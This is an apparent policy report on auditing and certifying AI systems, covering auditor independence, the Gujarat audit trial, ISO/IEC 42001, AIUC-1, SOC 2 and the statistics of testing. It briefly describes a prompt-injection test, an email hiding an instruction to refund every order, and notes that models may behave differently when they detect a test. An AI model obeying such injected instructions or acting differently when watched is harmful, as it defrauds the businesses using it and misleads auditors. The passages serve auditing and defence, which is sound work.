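ForHumanity separates consulting from auditing by contract. A "pre-audit service provider" works privately for the company, tells it what to fix, and bears no liability if the company later fails its audit. An auditor acts on behalf of the public, returns a finding of compliant or noncompliant without coaching the company, and is liable for falsely stating that the company complies. A firm may offer both services, but not to the same client within twelve months. Consultants and auditors also may not refer clients to each other "excessively", because a consultant who always sends clients to the same auditor will learn what that auditor lets through.

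Twelve months is a short gap, because a consultant could design the CV company's bias tests in January and audit them in February of the next year, when the company might still be using them unchanged. ForHumanity also does not define "excessively", though its own rules for drafting criteria would probably not allow such an undefined term.

ISO/IEC close more loopholes. A body that certifies a company's AI management may not advise it on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. Nor may it carry out the company's internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". Auditors may teach public courses but not courses for one client, and may point out a weakness but not recommend a particular solution.

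Rules of this kind, and much of New York City's definition of an independent auditor, deal with consulting fees but leave the audit fee itself in place.

### The auditee as customer

Suppose an auditor charges the CV company €20,000 a year and hopes to keep it as a client for another four years. Failing the company could cost the auditor €80,000 in fees. If a regulator rechecked one audit in five, the penalty for wrongly passing the company would have to be about €400,000 to offset that loss, and higher if a recheck might miss the problem.

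Auditors reply that their reputation is worth more to them than any single client. That can be true where the people who rely on an audit can tell good auditors from bad ones. Large investors sometimes can, but an employer comparing two certificates for CV software usually can't, and the companies that hire the auditors soon find out which ones are lenient.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who measures its emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

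The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. Duflo and colleagues left about half of the plants under the old rules and chose the other half at random for four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and typically within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
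- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, the auditors' reports were largely made up. For particulates from boiler chimneys, where the legal limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. When engineers measured the same chimneys, only 19% were in that band and 59% were over the limit. The low price of audits helps to explain this. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so auditors were probably not taking all of them.

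Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut that share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme cases. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old rules had very high readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the effect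 to 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They added the accuracy bonus a year later, and reported pollution at the affected plants jumped when it started. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, although the researchers did not randomise its timing.

### What carries over to algorithms

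Software auditors have the same commercial incentive to keep their clients as other auditors do. In Gujarat, in New York and under the EU's Digital Services Act, the auditee picks the auditor and can pick another one the next year. The six companies in the White House Accord will also hire their own auditors.

Back-checks could work better for some algorithms than for factories. A chimney's emissions vary from day to day, so a second reading will differ somewhat from the first even if both are accurate. If the CV company keeps a copy of the software and the applicants' records, a second auditor can recompute the impact ratio and should get the same number. If the first auditor reported 0.85 and the second gets 0.75, someone has made a mistake or lied.

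The method fails when there is no number to compare. Suppose one auditor accepts the provider's reasons for its accuracy threshold and a second rejects them. Both may be honest, so a regulator could not fairly cut the first one's pay. Most audit criteria for algorithms concern processes, and a back-check of those would mainly measure how much auditors disagree, which is worth knowing but does not show whether they are honest.

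Gujarat also had legal limits, hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms. Its regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and about a tenth of the plants had lost a utility connection at least once in the year before the trial. New York City's bias audit has no pass mark, so even an honest report need not have any consequences for the employer. Only a few developers make frontier models, and few auditors are able to examine them. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if there were only three firms to choose from and two already advised the developer.

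### The breast implants that passed

An auditor can also fail without biasing its report. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) describes such a case. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed PIP's quality system. It made eight announced visits to the company between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected its business records or had the implants examined. The French authorities discovered the silicone in 2010.

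Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The German courts asked the Court of Justice what EU law had required of the notified body.

The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but they had to act with all due diligence and stay alert. If evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, they had to take every step needed to decide whether its certificate could stand. In a press summary, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court added that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim damages.

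This leaves a gap, because an auditor who never looks at the invoices is unlikely to find the evidence that would require it to look at them.

French courts have disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland, the certifier in the PIP breast implant scandal, is liable. In May 2021 a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in a case brought by 2,700 women, according to Reuters' *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal* (2021). Other appeal courts reached very different decisions. In 2023 France's highest court overturned all or part of the rulings of three appeal courts and sent the case to Lyon, according to the company's own account, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). In 2024 the highest court held that the certifier could be liable because it should have carried out unannounced inspections or inspections prompted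 by the facts, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

TÜV Rheinland replies that PIP deceived it with extensive false documentation, and the criminal courts found that it was a victim of the fraud. It also says that its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the finished product. No court seems to have found that it was lenient with PIP to keep the contract. The case is better evidence about audit methods than about fees, because it shows that an auditor can miss a deliberate deception for ten years when it relies on documents the auditee has chosen, during visits the auditee expects.

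The CV company could deceive its auditor in the same way, by documenting one model and selling another. The auditor could check for this, as with the invoices, by comparing a digital fingerprint of the audited software with that of the software running at an employer on a day the auditor picks. A criterion could require this comparison, which would take minutes.

### Six remedies compared

| Remedy | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
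|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The auditee cannot shop for a lenient one | The auditee may offer a bribe |
| Fixed fees from a common pool | The fee does not depend on the result | The auditor may take the money and skip the work |
| Rotation | No client lasts long enough to be worth protecting | A lenient reputation still attracts the next client |
| Liability | Missing a fault can cost the auditor money | Victims may wait more than a decade for an answer |
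| Published methods | Outsiders can spot weak tests | Auditees can prepare for the tests |
| Oversight of auditors | False reports are more likely to come to light | The overseer needs access and expertise |

Duflo and colleagues argue that several of these measures work only in combination. Without back-checks, an auditee can undermine higher auditor pay by making a side payment to the auditor. Back-checks do little if auditees still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors still win more business. Assigning auditors also requires a fixed price that covers the cost of the work.

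Mandatory auditor rotation has the weakest record. Gujarat already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports, but the reports were still unreliable. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation after the Enron scandal, but Congress did not adopt it.

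Liability is more promising, provided that the people harmed can collect damages. ISO/IEC require certification bodies to have insurance or other cover in proportion to their clients' turnover, and an insurer has its own reasons to ask how carefully a body works. But a rejected job applicant would find it harder to collect than PIP's victims, who could point to the industrial silicone in their implants. The applicant would first have to find out that the software was at fault, and then show that a better audit would have caught the problem.

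Rules provide for several forms of oversight. Accreditation bodies review certification bodies, and California will keep a register of AI auditors. ForHumanity requires its licensees to submit the audit reports and working papers it selects for inspection, which is close to a back-check on documents. But ForHumanity also collects a fee when its licensees are paid, so unlike a public overseer, it would lose income by expelling a busy one.

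A city could copy the Gujarat arrangement almost exactly for a bias audit with a fixed formula. It would keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them at random, charge every employer the same fee for a similar audit and have a second auditor recompute a fifth of the results. Employers would object that a randomly assigned auditor might not understand their software, which is a reason to limit the draw to auditors with suitable experience. They could also no longer bargain over price, but that bargaining was part of the problem in Gujarat. Back-checks are less reliable where the criteria call for judgement, so it is probably better for a public body to read the working papers and make some surprise visits.

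### Too few people with both skills

All of this assumes there are enough competent auditors to assign. An AI auditor needs to know how to gather evidence and how machine learning fails, and few people have trained in both. The United Kingdom's plan for the shortage is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025). It counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with an estimated 12,500 employees, but calls the quality of what they sell "currently unclear". Certifications in AI assurance skills exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

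Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that assurance firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. The firms also struggle to get training data and other details about the systems they audit, sometimes because clients want to protect trade secrets and sometimes because clients never recorded the information.

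The department considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that assurance firms use, and accrediting the firms. It preferred to start with individuals. It argued that there were too few standards for accrediting firms, and that certifying a process could suggest a consensus that experts had not reached. UKAS was only piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. But even for individuals, the department thought it was too early to set up a regulated profession.

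In its roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government planned a consortium and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, which was due to open in spring 2026. The consortium's tasks for its first year included a code of ethics and a skills framework, according to BCS's *Government launches Roadmap to Trusted Third-party AI Assurance*. BCS, the professional body for IT, had called for a register of AI assurance professionals and would be a natural candidate to run one. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, and it is unclear how much of the plan its successor has carried out.

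Starting with individuals is a sensible response to the shortage, but it does not address the payment problem. The audit firms in Gujarat that worked under both sets of rules had the same knowledge at every plant but used it more honestly where the plant was not paying them. A register would still help a regulator that wanted to assign auditors, because the regulator would need a list to choose from.

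## Certificates for organisations and for AI agents

A company may also want a certificate that no law requires. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the company manages AI. AIUC-1, a newer scheme, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks such as issuing refunds, often without a person checking each step.

### How a company gets certified against ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing the development or use of AI. The CV company would first decide which of its activities to cover. Its managers would adopt an AI policy, set objectives and assign responsibilities. Staff would assess the risks of the software and, separately, its possible effects on individuals and society. Further clauses cover resources and competence, daily operation, internal audits, management reviews and the correction of mistakes.

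An annex lists 38 controls (measures for reducing risk) on subjects such as data quality, testing and suppliers. The company writes a "statement of applicability", in which it lists the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others.

The certification body audits the company in two stages. It first reads the documents to see whether the company is ready. It then interviews staff and samples records to check whether people work as the documents describe. For example, the auditor might pick one release of the CV software and ask for the test report and the name of the person who approved it.

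The certificate lasts three years. The first surveillance audit typically takes place 9 to 12 months after certification and the second after 21 to 24 months, according to StartISO's *Module 5*, part of an online training course. The company needs a recertification audit before the certificate expires.

### How a certified company can sell biased software

Suppose the CV company's risk committee decides to accept any impact ratio above 0.7 for women, because customers dislike the changes a stricter limit would require. Engineers test the software, get 0.75 and record the result, and a manager approves the release. The auditor finds a documented limit, a completed test and the right signature. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit of its own, so the company can get its certificate while its software selects women at three-quarters of the rate for men.

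The auditor could object if the company had never considered the effects on women, since the standard requires an impact assessment, but would find it much harder to object to a limit that the company has discussed and justified.

The choice of scope can also mislead buyers. The company could certify only the team that builds its customer-service chatbot and then advertise itself as "ISO/IEC 42001 certified". The scope appears on the certificate, but an employer who saw only the logo would not know that nobody had audited the work on the CV software.

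The certificate is still useful. A company that keeps no records would struggle to get one, so a certified company can probably find out who approved a release and what tests it passed. That makes a fault easier to trace after a complaint.

### Why the AI Act needed a different standard

In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accepts that ISO/IEC 42001 helps companies set up an AI management system. The Commission objected to the standard's objectives and its concept of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, and a company usually assesses it against its own objectives. Losing a customer can count as a risk, and the company decides how much risk to accept. The AI Act instead defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. An impact ratio of 0.75 might be tolerable for the CV company's business but still harm the women it rejects.

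The objectives differ because the Act uses quality management to ensure that high-risk systems meet its requirements, as the Commission's Joint Research Centre explains, whereas a company certified against ISO/IEC 42001 mainly has to work towards objectives it set itself. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, the draft of EN 18286, has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so certified companies should be able to reuse some of their work.

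### AIUC-1 and its tests of AI agents

The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Goldman (2025) reports in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that its chief executive, Rune Kvist, previously worked at Anthropic and that another founder was chief operating officer of the AI evaluator METR. KPMG, which holds an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its AI products, says that AIUC developed the AIUC-1 standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, an American research non-profit.

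AIUC-1 has about fifty requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Many concern documents, as in ISO/IEC 42001. For example, a company must write plans for when its agent fails. It must also have outsiders test the agent at least every three months for harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorised actions, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The certificate lasts a year and depends on those tests.

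Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails. An AIUC-1 tester could send an email containing a hidden instruction to refund every order, an attack known as prompt injection, and see whether the agent issues the refunds. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 might instead check that the company has a procedure for dealing with such attacks.

AIUC uses more than 5,000 test scenarios modelled on real failures. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, points out that many of these are variants of the same attack, such as one instruction in several languages. The number of scenarios matters less than whether they suit the tools and permissions of the agent under test.

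AIUC publishes its requirements, but buyers can learn much less about what counts as passing. The requirements that CompliancePoint lists oblige a company to have its agent tested but do not specify a passing score, so one certified agent might block 99% of attacks and another 90%. Mindgard also found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test. A company may "implement or document" its guardrails against misuse in cyberattacks, which seems to let it pass with paperwork alone.

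AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to check that the audit covered the version they will use and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

### AIUC's stake in certification and insurance

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance for certified agents. Outside firms such as Schellman and BSI audit the company's evidence and procedures.

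*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process for Schellman, the first approved auditor. AIUC finds the gaps in a company's controls, helps the company close them and then tests the agent. The auditor then does the full audit. AIUC has a reason to pass an agent that it helped to fix. ISO/IEC 17065 bans consultancy, so a certification body that follows it could not work this way.

AIUC's founders reply that claims on certified agents would cost AIUC money. Kvist told Goldman that safer agents would be cheaper to insure, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. That pricing would reward accurate tests, but how strongly depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It arranges policies for a licensed insurer and earns a commission, possibly with a bonus when claims are low.

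Suppose AIUC sells policies with $10 million a year in premiums and earns 15% of that. It gets $1.5 million even if an agent leaks a customer database and the insurer has to pay out $20 million. AIUC has some reason to be strict, because it might then lose its bonus and eventually its insurer, but it has much less at stake than the insurer does.

### The pairing with SOC 2 reports

Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls, such as those for security and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification on 19 October 2026. They call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It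 combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

The two fit together well. For the shop's agent, a SOC 2 report could cover who has access to the supplier's servers, and the AIUC-1 tests could cover whether a customer can trick the agent into paying a refund. The AICPA's support also gives AIUC the backing of an established profession, which partly answers Zeltser's objection that AIUC-1 was a "standard" only on AIUC's own authority. AIUC still has an interest in selling insurance.

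The SOC 2 half may soon change. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that the AICPA is taking comments on revised criteria until 15 January 2027.

### UL 3115 and products that contain AI

UL Solutions, an American company known for testing electrical products, certifies products with built-in AI against UL 3115, a set of safety criteria that it wrote. According to I-Connect007's *UL Solutions Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Safety Certification Services*, UL calls this an "outline of investigation", a form it uses for new technologies that do not yet have an established UL standard.

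According to the trade site AI CERTs, UL's certificate lasts three years, with yearly surveillance visits, and UL can suspend it if the product changes. The manufacturer may refer to the UL mark only for products the mark covers. A similar rule for ISO/IEC 42001 would stop the CV company from using its chatbot team's certificate to sell CV software.

| Scheme | What it mainly covers | Technical tests of the product | Repeat checks |
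|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Not required of the auditor | Yearly audits |
| SOC 2 | A supplier's general controls | Not of an agent's behaviour | Usually a new report each year |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent | Yes | Tests every three months, yearly audit |
| UL 3115 | A product containing AI | Yes | Yearly visits |

Some suppliers hold several certificates. Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to audit firms, has the first three, and Schellman audited it for AIUC-1 (Bramwell (2026), in *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*).

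### Why untrustworthy websites had more privacy seals

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than average, although buyers may assume the opposite. Website owners paid the certifier, TRUSTe, to display the seal. Edelman checked about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software signed up at sites with new email addresses to count the resulting junk mail, and installed downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware.

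Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

By Bayes' rule, a seal should increase a visitor's trust only if

> P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site)

In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

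Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer attracts mainly the worse sellers because sellers know their own quality and buyers can't see it. A company that distributes spyware gains much more from a seal than a famous shop does, because customers already trust the shop. If the certifier checks very little, the seal costs both about the same, so the spyware company is more likely to buy one.

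TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' self-assessments. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. The share of untrustworthy sites among its members rose from zero in 1998 to 3.4% in January 2006. To estimate this trend, Edelman had to assume that sites had behaved in the past as they did later.

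TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that it rejected 12% of applicants and required every successful applicant to change something first. These figures suggest that it did check applicants, but not that it rejected the right ones. A better defence is that its rules covered privacy and did not forbid spyware or large volumes of email, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But visitors took the seal as a sign of general honesty, and buyers could easily read an ISO/IEC 42001 logo the same way.

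### Features that keep bad applicants out

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, which is encouraging but weak evidence because the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. When Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnLine sites appeared less trustworthy than others, but that difference was not significant either. BBBOnLine was also slow to approve applicants and later stopped accepting new ones. A strict scheme may struggle to survive if customers can't tell it from a lax one.

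A certification scheme protects best when bad products fail its test. The owner of an agent that gives refunds to anyone who asks has to repair it before it can pass a serious AIUC-1 test, so certification costs that owner more than it costs a careful competitor. ISO/IEC 42001 offers less of this protection, because a company with good records can qualify as easily with biased software as with fair software. However, unlike AIUC-1, it has accredited certification bodies.

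Edelman suggests publishing complaints and making certifiers liable for careless decisions. An AI scheme could also publish each certificate's scope, the test scores, and every refusal or withdrawal. Companies with weak products would then have more to lose by applying. No study seems to have compared certified and uncertified AI products yet, as Edelman did with websites.

Insurance could act as a guarantee. An insurer that covers an agent has to pay valid claims, so it has a direct reason to care whether the tests are any good. TRUSTe, by contrast, told visitors in its terms not to rely on its certifications.

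### Procurement, insurance and legal protection

Voluntary certificates matter most when someone with money or legal authority asks for them. In procurement, a large customer often does so when comparing suppliers. Since June 2026, suppliers in the Cloud Security Alliance's security registry have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries, so that customers can find certified agents (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Alliance helped to develop AIUC-1, so the listing is not an independent endorsement.

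ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, and the policy covers what the agents do for its customers, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. ElevenLabs says the test results persuaded "leading insurers" to offer cover (Coverager, *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*). Demand for such policies will probably grow. The insurer Cowbell launched separate AI agent cover for smaller businesses in November 2026, as a growing number of standard policies exclude such risks (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Suppliers that can't get ordinary cover have a strong reason to accept an insurer's tests.

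The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers companies a limited safe harbour, which is protection from liability if they meet certain conditions. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The Act names a framework from the US standards agency NIST but accepts others. A company could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 qualifies and use its certificate as evidence, but the certificate alone would not prove that it had complied.

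Safe harbours can make adverse selection worse, because the companies most likely to break the law gain the most from protection. A legislature that wants to reward certified companies should therefore choose schemes that a company with a dangerous product would fail.

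## Testing a learning system against fixed criteria

A certification scheme can fail a dangerous product only if its auditors can detect the danger. This is difficult with software that learns, because auditors must judge how it will treat millions of inputs from the few they can try. Suppose a scheme sets this criterion for the CV company: "The software shall misread a required qualification in fewer than 1 in 1,000 CVs." An auditor can recognise a single misreading by comparing the CV with what the software extracted from it, but showing that misreadings are that rare takes much more work.

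### From scoping to opinion

The company and the auditor first agree on the target of evaluation, including the software's version, its settings and the kinds of applicants it handles. A narrow target can hide problems, for instance if the CV company submits its standard product while a large retailer uses a custom version with a different cut-off. Auditors can also miss problems by testing components separately. The component that reads CVs and the one that scores them might each work well alone, but a mismatch in date formats between them could produce a false two-year career gap.

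The auditor then collects design documents, test reports, logs and complaints, though some of these may not exist. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, explain that developers often see documentation as optional and time-consuming, partly because they work on several projects at once. Interviews can fill some of the gaps and reveal where practice departs from the manual, for instance if an engineer mentions that the team skips the second review before an urgent release.

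Before testing, the auditor should write down how many CVs to use, how to choose them, what counts as a misreading and how many misreadings the software may make. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends registering such decisions in advance so that nobody can reframe the question after seeing the results.

After the test, the auditor grades the findings by severity. The company can add a missing date to a test report in a minute, but if the software misreads too many CVs, the company must repair it and the auditor must test it again. The company may correct factual errors in the draft report but should have no say in the conclusions. The final opinion should be narrow enough for an employer to see what it covers: "Version 4.2 misread no required qualification in 2,995 CVs that we drew at random from the applications employers received in March."

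### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the software scores CVs that the auditor supplies | How it has treated real applicants |
| Data and logs | Actual selection rates, and whether test CVs were also in the training data | Anything the company did not record or hand over |
| Model internals | What the software relies on, and how it behaves when the auditor modifies it | What data the company trained it on |
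| Staff | Who makes decisions, and whether people follow the procedures | What staff do not know or will not say |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an auditor needs at least to be able to query the system. Queries are a powerful way to test software because an auditor can submit the same CV thousands of times under different names, which would be hard to do with a human recruiter. But the article goes too far when it says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. The company could connect the auditor to a different version from the one employers use, and models may behave differently when they detect a test.

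Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors with access to a model's internals can mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its outputs and retrain it. With this access, an auditor of the CV software might find that it uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. Access to internals does not usually include the training data, so the auditor may still need the company's records. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors must disclose their access and methods for readers to interpret the results properly.

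Audits cost more when the auditor has deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an audit of a leading AI company could cost $300,000 to $600,000 if the auditor mainly queries one system for a few weeks or months. An audit with partial access to internals, extensive documents and interviews across the company might cost $1 million or more. In the more expensive audit, the auditor can rerun a sample of the company's own tests and find out whether the company reported only the favourable results.

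Companies also worry about leaks. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a secure environment that protects both the company's model and the auditor's tests, but so far only on small systems not in production.

### How many tests a pass takes

If the software misreads a share *p* of all CVs, the chance that it gets through *n* randomly chosen CVs without a misreading is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

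> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains that medical researchers use the same formula when no patient in a small trial suffers a particular side effect. If the software reads 100 CVs without an error, the auditor has shown only that it misreads fewer than about 3 in 100. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs 2,995 tests without an error, according to Kaur.

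An auditor who allows one failure has to count the chance of exactly one misreading as well:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives about 4,740 tests. The extra tests protect the company from bad luck. Good software can easily fail a test that allows no mistakes:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
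|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | over 99% |

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system that fails about half as often as the limit allows, like the one in the third column. It sets the number of tests to limit both the chance of passing a bad system and the chance of failing a good one. A scheme owner who considers only the first risk may write a test that careful companies usually fail.

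Testing becomes impractical for very rare failures. An auditor would need about 300,000 clean tests to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point to aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They propose that a public authority should fix an acceptable failure rate for an AI system, and the range of inputs it applies to, before testing. That value judgement should rest with a public authority. But one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without a failure to confirm the aviation figure by testing alone. Aviation certifiers also require a fully traceable development process, so the comparison supports process criteria as well as numerical ones.

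### When a clean result proves less than it seems

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the auditor drew each test independently from the inputs the software will receive. If the auditor used only typed CVs from graduates, the result would be no evidence of how the software handles paper CVs that delivery drivers photograph with their phones. The software could pass all 2,995 tests and still misread one photograph in ten. As Kaur shows, a clean result in one population puts no upper limit on failures in another unless something links the two.

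A random sample from the right population only partly solves this. If 5% of applicants send photographs of their CVs, the sample of 2,995 will include about 150 photographs, and finding no failures among them can only bound the failure rate for photographs at 2%. A scheme owner who wants the limit of 1 in 1,000 to hold for photographs has to require about 3,000 of them.

Kaur found a mismatch of this kind in AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests for testing chatbots. By two measures of similarity, their prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. The designers wanted to imitate attackers, while the real queries came from ordinary users, so the mismatch does not discredit the collections. But a company could not use the collections to estimate how often its chatbot gives harmful answers in everyday use.

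Reusing test data can make software look more accurate than it is. Suppose the software misreads 30 of 3,000 test CVs and engineers adjust it until it reads all 30 correctly. A second test on the same CVs would show no errors, although the software might still misread close to 1% of new ones. The auditor therefore needs CVs that the engineers have not seen.

Even with fresh CVs, the auditor must report every attempt. Software with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of processing 2,995 CVs without a failure. If the company could take the test ten times and submit its best result, the chance would rise to 40%.

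Tests that resemble each other also count for less. An auditor might take 300 CVs and make ten versions of each with different layouts. If the software misreads one version, it is more likely to misread the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by

> 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 tests are worth about 1,580, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 530. This is only an approximation, but it is better than treating all 3,000 as independent.

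The meaning of a test result also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had led Claude 2 to produce at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that a reader can therefore estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

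### Fairness measures that cannot all be met

A scheme owner might reasonably want hiring software to select men and women at similar rates, make mistakes equally often in both groups, and be equally reliable when it recommends someone from either group. If a larger share of one group is qualified, useful software usually cannot do all three.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

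| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants put forward | 80 | 40 |
| Unqualified applicants put forward | 10 | 15 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 27.5% |
| Qualified share of those put forward | 89% | 73% |

The error rates are identical, but the impact ratio is 0.61, well below four-fifths. The share of selected candidates who are qualified is also smaller among women than among men. To select women at the same rate as men, the software would have to select 90 women, at least 40 of whom would be unqualified.

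If *r* is the share of applicants who are qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants put forward and *f* the share of unqualified applicants put forward, then:

> Selection rate = *rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*
>
> Qualified share of those put forward = *rt* ÷ [*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

Suppose *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *r* differs. The selection rates then match only if *t* equals *f*, meaning the software cannot tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones. If the software puts forward any qualified applicants, the qualified shares match only if *f* is zero, meaning it never puts forward an unqualified applicant.

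Two sensible criteria in the same scheme could therefore push companies towards worse software. If a scheme required both equal error rates and an impact ratio of at least 0.8, the company in the example could comply by putting forward more than a third of the unqualified applicants in both groups.

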